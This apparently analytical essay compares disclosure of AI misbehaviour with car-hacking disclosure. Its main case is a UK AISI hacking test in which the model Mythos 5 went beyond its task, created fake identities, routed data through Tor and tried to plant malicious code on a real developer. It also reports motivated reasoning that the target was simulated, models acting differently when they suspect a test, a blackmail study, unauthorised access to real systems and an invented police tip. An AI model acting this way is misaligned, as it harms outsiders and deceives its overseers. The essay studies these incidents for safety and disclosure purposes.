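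AISI's security staff noticed the attack because the model had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and published an account a week later. AISI named the two models that had gone outside the test but not the other five, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* pointed out. It did not name the software project either, but it worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had contacted. Those users could then protect themselves without being publicly identified, whereas the Impala's owners had no such private warning.

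AISI accepted part of the blame. It had misconfigured the instructions in a number of runs, so the exercise wrongly appeared to the model to be unsolvable within the rules. It also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought such an instruction necessary. But Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where it had the information it needed.

Anthropic's first public response focused on the testing. The company said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" capable agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October it was more critical of its own model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and called the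 episode "a serious failure of alignment".

Anthropic also replayed the worst run many times without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the results. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early in the run, but in only 13% after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that it might harm real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when researchers edited the transcript to show that the developers were real. Anthropic suggested that the model had built up a kind of "momentum".

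AISI published its own analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on the same day. In long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. A simulator with no internet access then supplied the results of the model's next actions.

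With about four additions, Mythos 5 would more often than not say, if asked, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 samples. These results are consistent with Anthropic's, since AISI intervened when the model was already about to submit the code, and an early warning apparently helped much more than a late one.

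### One named model or an industry's problem

The university teams had left out the Impala's name partly because they thought the whole industry had the same problem. AISI found a better way to make that point, which was to test several companies' products and name them all. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

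| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

No company could conclude from this table that only its competitors had the problem, and customers could still tell the models apart. The university teams had tested only one model of car. AI evaluators can compare products more cheaply because they can run the same test on many models.

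A low score may not mean that a model is safe. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not carry out the attack, their stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. The other models' stated reasons were more often that the attack was harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore have scored higher if the attack had been easier.

### The objection that scenarios are contrived

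People who doubt simulated studies often object that the researchers invented the scenario. Like the physical-access objection to car hacking, this objection combines two claims, that the situation would rarely arise and that the result means little even if it does. For simulated studies, the reason given for the second claim is that the model may have taken the scenario for fiction.

A remote attack answered the first half of the objection for cars, and the GitHub case partly answered it for AI. The maintainer was real, and nobody had asked the model to deceive him. But AISI had switched off the filters and, in some runs, given the model what looked like an impossible task. AISI noted that the public could not buy the models in this configuration, but iTnews reported that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers without the safety filters it builds into Fable 5, the generally available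 version.

The second half of the objection was harder to answer because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the maintainer was simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues examined its reasons. When they asked the model whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file in his project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that he was a bot. Many human programmers have such a file. In 12% of its answers, the model treated the year 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June 2026.

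The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. The one-sidedness is suggestive, but it may be partly an artefact. The maintainer was real, so the researchers were less likely to judge an argument for that conclusion invalid. Their stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company.

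The most developed critique of this kind of research came from AISI itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes, described the animals in human terms and often lacked proper controls or a clear theory to test. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in research on scheming. They wanted better evidence, but did not deny that AI systems might scheme.

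AISI's 2026 investigation meets several of their demands. It reports how often each model attacked, varies one feature of the situation while holding the rest constant, and compares each model's actions with its statements. It labels its quoted examples as cherry-picked. "Motivated reasoning" is still a human term, but the researchers define it by a pattern that others can look for. They also acknowledge that their explanation in terms of training is indirect, because they do not know how Anthropic trained the model.

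Other parts of the critique still apply. The researchers relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour. Another Claude model, Opus 5, simulated the environment in the 100 exercises and classified the results. Every experiment involved hacking exercises, so the results don't show how Mythos 5 would behave in other settings, such as an accounts department.

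The car researchers had an easier task in one respect. They only had to show that an attack was possible, because an attacker would supply the intention. Researchers who study AI misbehaviour must also show that the model is likely to misbehave, which AISI has called "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what a model can do. A single run on a real target proves that the behaviour is possible, but showing that it is likely takes many runs under conditions close to ordinary use.

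Such evidence is harder to collect from newer models because they more often notice that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of the simulated hacking exercises. Anthropic's later models did so much more often and attacked much less. They may have attacked less because they are better behaved or because they are better at recognising a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

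cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, made a useful proposal about this. Anthropic had reported that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But it gave little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved otherwise. Measuring that difference would do more to answer the contrived-scenario objection than another frightening scenario would.

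Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real work as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic contained such reasoning. They recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real. This is sound advice about what to record, but a rate measured in a simulation is still not a forecast of behaviour in real use. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

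### Who controls publication

Anyone could buy a Jeep, and Fiat Chrysler had no say in what Miller and Valasek published about theirs. An outside evaluator who wants to study an unreleased AI model, or read the full reasoning behind its actions, needs the developer's permission, and the developer can attach conditions.

Anthropic set out its terms for evaluators in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its own employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

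OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These terms resemble coordinated disclosure, but a security researcher who cannot agree with a company can usually publish everything anyway, while an embedded evaluator who did that would break an agreement and probably lose access. A short delay is reasonable if it lets a developer fix something or warn people at risk. The danger is a delay with no end date, which is roughly what General Motors got for several years without asking. Redactions can also remove details that other researchers need to check a finding.

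AISI's investigation shows that such an arrangement can still produce an unflattering report. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic worked from the same unredacted transcripts, and each organisation published its own analysis. AISI put Anthropic's model at the top of its table and questioned whether the company's newer models were really better behaved. But AISI is a government body with its own evidence, and a small non-profit might find it harder to be as blunt.

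Outside scrutiny can have an effect before the outsiders publish anything. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

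People whom a model has harmed or misled may care more about how quickly the problem is reported than about who writes the report. Bot Mutiny also describes a test in which a Claude model sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October. The police called the two months it had taken to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

### A warning that named no algorithm

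On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* did not name the algorithms or describe the methods. This was a security finding rather than AI misbehaviour, but it is a good test of whether a warning has to name the product at fault.

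Three days before the public statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was valid and that it concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own adoption of the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

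So the officials who had to act needed neither a public name nor a visible victim. They could learn the details privately, had the expertise to judge them and could recommend an existing remedy. In 2011 NHTSA also knew privately whose car the university teams had attacked, but it had no experts on the subject and General Motors had no repair. The contrast suggests that a public name matters less when the private recipient can judge the details and has a remedy available. This evidence is early, though, because officials have so far given advice and most of the work of replacing the algorithms remains to be done.

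Leaving out the names still caused problems for everyone else. According to Bloomingbit (December 2026), Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the announcement, and the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Investors had been in much the same position as readers of the university papers, who could not tell whether their own car was at risk.

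| Finding | Product named? | Target | Visible harm? | Remedy available? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail study, 2025 | Yes | Simulated | No | No single repair | More simulated tests |
| Anthropic's four incidents, disclosed July–September 2026 | Yes | Real systems | Unauthorised access | Yes, for the tests | Much wider search of transcripts |
| AISI's hacking exercise, July 2026 | Two of seven models | Real developers | Attempted deception; no lasting harm found | Yes, for the tests; uncertain for the model | Tests stopped; tighter controls |
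| Cryptography statement, December 2026 | No | Algorithms in use | No | Yes, newer standards | Officials urged a faster change |

This table, like the one for cars, is limited because its cases differ in several ways at once. It does show that the clearest early action came where somebody already had a remedy. AISI could disconnect its own tests, and network operators had newer standards to adopt. The blackmail study named more models than any of the others, but it did not identify a defective part that their developers could replace.

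### Where the analogy with cars fails

Miller and Valasek had no stake in Fiat Chrysler, but AI developers often report on their own models, so readers have to judge a company that is both researcher and maker. A company's admission that its product deceived people is more believable than a boast because it could put off customers, but it can also advertise the product's power. Tom's Hardware (2026) called Anthropic's marketing for Mythos possibly "heavy on the spin and deliberately fearmongering for attention". Outside testing helps to settle such doubts, which is one reason the publication terms matter.

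AISI, which reported the GitHub incident, was also partly responsible for it, because it had connected the models to the internet without monitoring designed to catch this behaviour as it happened. AISI was the organisation best able to make the first repair, and it did so before the public knew of the problem. The incident rather than the publicity must therefore have prompted those first steps.

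A second difference is that US law has no equivalent of a vehicle recall for an AI model that deceives people. The Record, reporting on AISI's disclosure in August, said that the recent incidents had "rattled policymakers" and raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. In 2015 NHTSA could respond to that kind of alarm with a legally backed request, but officials worried about Mythos 5 have no similar process for making one to Anthropic.

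There may also be no repair for a model's misbehaviour. Fiat Chrysler could close an open port and an engineer could check that it was closed, but nobody can point to the line of code that made Mythos 5 create fake accounts. AISI responded by planning tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task was solvable. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI also committed to run such tests without internet access until it had stronger controls. These measures resemble Sprint's block on the Jeep's cellular port, which stopped the attack without changing the car. In its October summary, AISI (2026) argued that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected".

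Anthropic's newer models may be a partial repair. In the company's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased model began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. But this is not a repair if the models held back only because they suspected they were being tested. AI evaluators cannot yet trust their tests as much as NHTSA's engineers could trust their test of the Jeep, because a car radio cannot detect a test and close its port in response.

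The remedy for a flaw is sometimes only a better warning. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes an event at which hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. For two days, representatives of the model's developer judged whether each report contained enough evidence to justify changing the safety documentation. Such a change is more like correcting a car's manual than replacing a part, but accurate documentation is still useful.

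The case for naming a misbehaving AI model is stronger than the case for naming a vulnerable car, because a model can misbehave without an attacker, so its name is less useful to attackers. Customers also need the name more than any other detail, to choose another model or supervise this one more closely. Publishing a complete test is less clearly beneficial, because a developer could train its next model to pass that particular test.

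### Staged drama and credibility

The Christian Science Monitor's *Jeep hackers* (2015) reports that Miller and Valasek maintained that hacking a journalist's car on a highway was the only real way to bring about change. More than a million people had watched the film of the hack by the time the two men spoke at a conference that August, but this does not show that the recall depended on it.

AI researchers have more reason than Miller and Valasek to be wary of drama. Viewers of the Jeep film might have called it reckless, but they could hardly have called it fiction. A blackmail plot at an invented company is easy to dismiss as fiction, and readers who feel tricked once may discount the next finding, even if it involves a real victim. Something similar happened to the university teams. Critics objected that their first attack required plugging a device into the car, and that objection persisted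 after the teams showed they could attack a car by telephone.

Attention can also discourage companies from looking for flaws. Participants in a workshop described in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) thought that flaws in AI attracted more notice than many ordinary software flaws, and that this gave organisations a strong incentive not to disclose AI flaws. Some organisations might prefer not to find them. A developer that expects headlines about rogue AI when it publishes a bad result has a reason to run fewer tests.

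The GitHub case was dramatic, though nobody had staged it. It gave journalists a fake identity, a suspicious maintainer and a model that, according to Constantin, responded, "I don't think your warning is fair". AISI published its numbers and its own mistakes alongside the story, and asked readers to interpret it "with caution and nuance". At least one news outlet, The Record, quoted that request in its report.

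Researchers could make their findings more persuasive by deliberately testing models on real people, but that would repeat the worst part of the St Louis drive, which involved the drivers behind the Jeep without their agreement. The maintainer had not agreed to take part either. AISI's later experiments used no real targets, and they revealed more than the accident had about when Mythos 5 attacks, how it justifies its attacks and which other models behave the same way.
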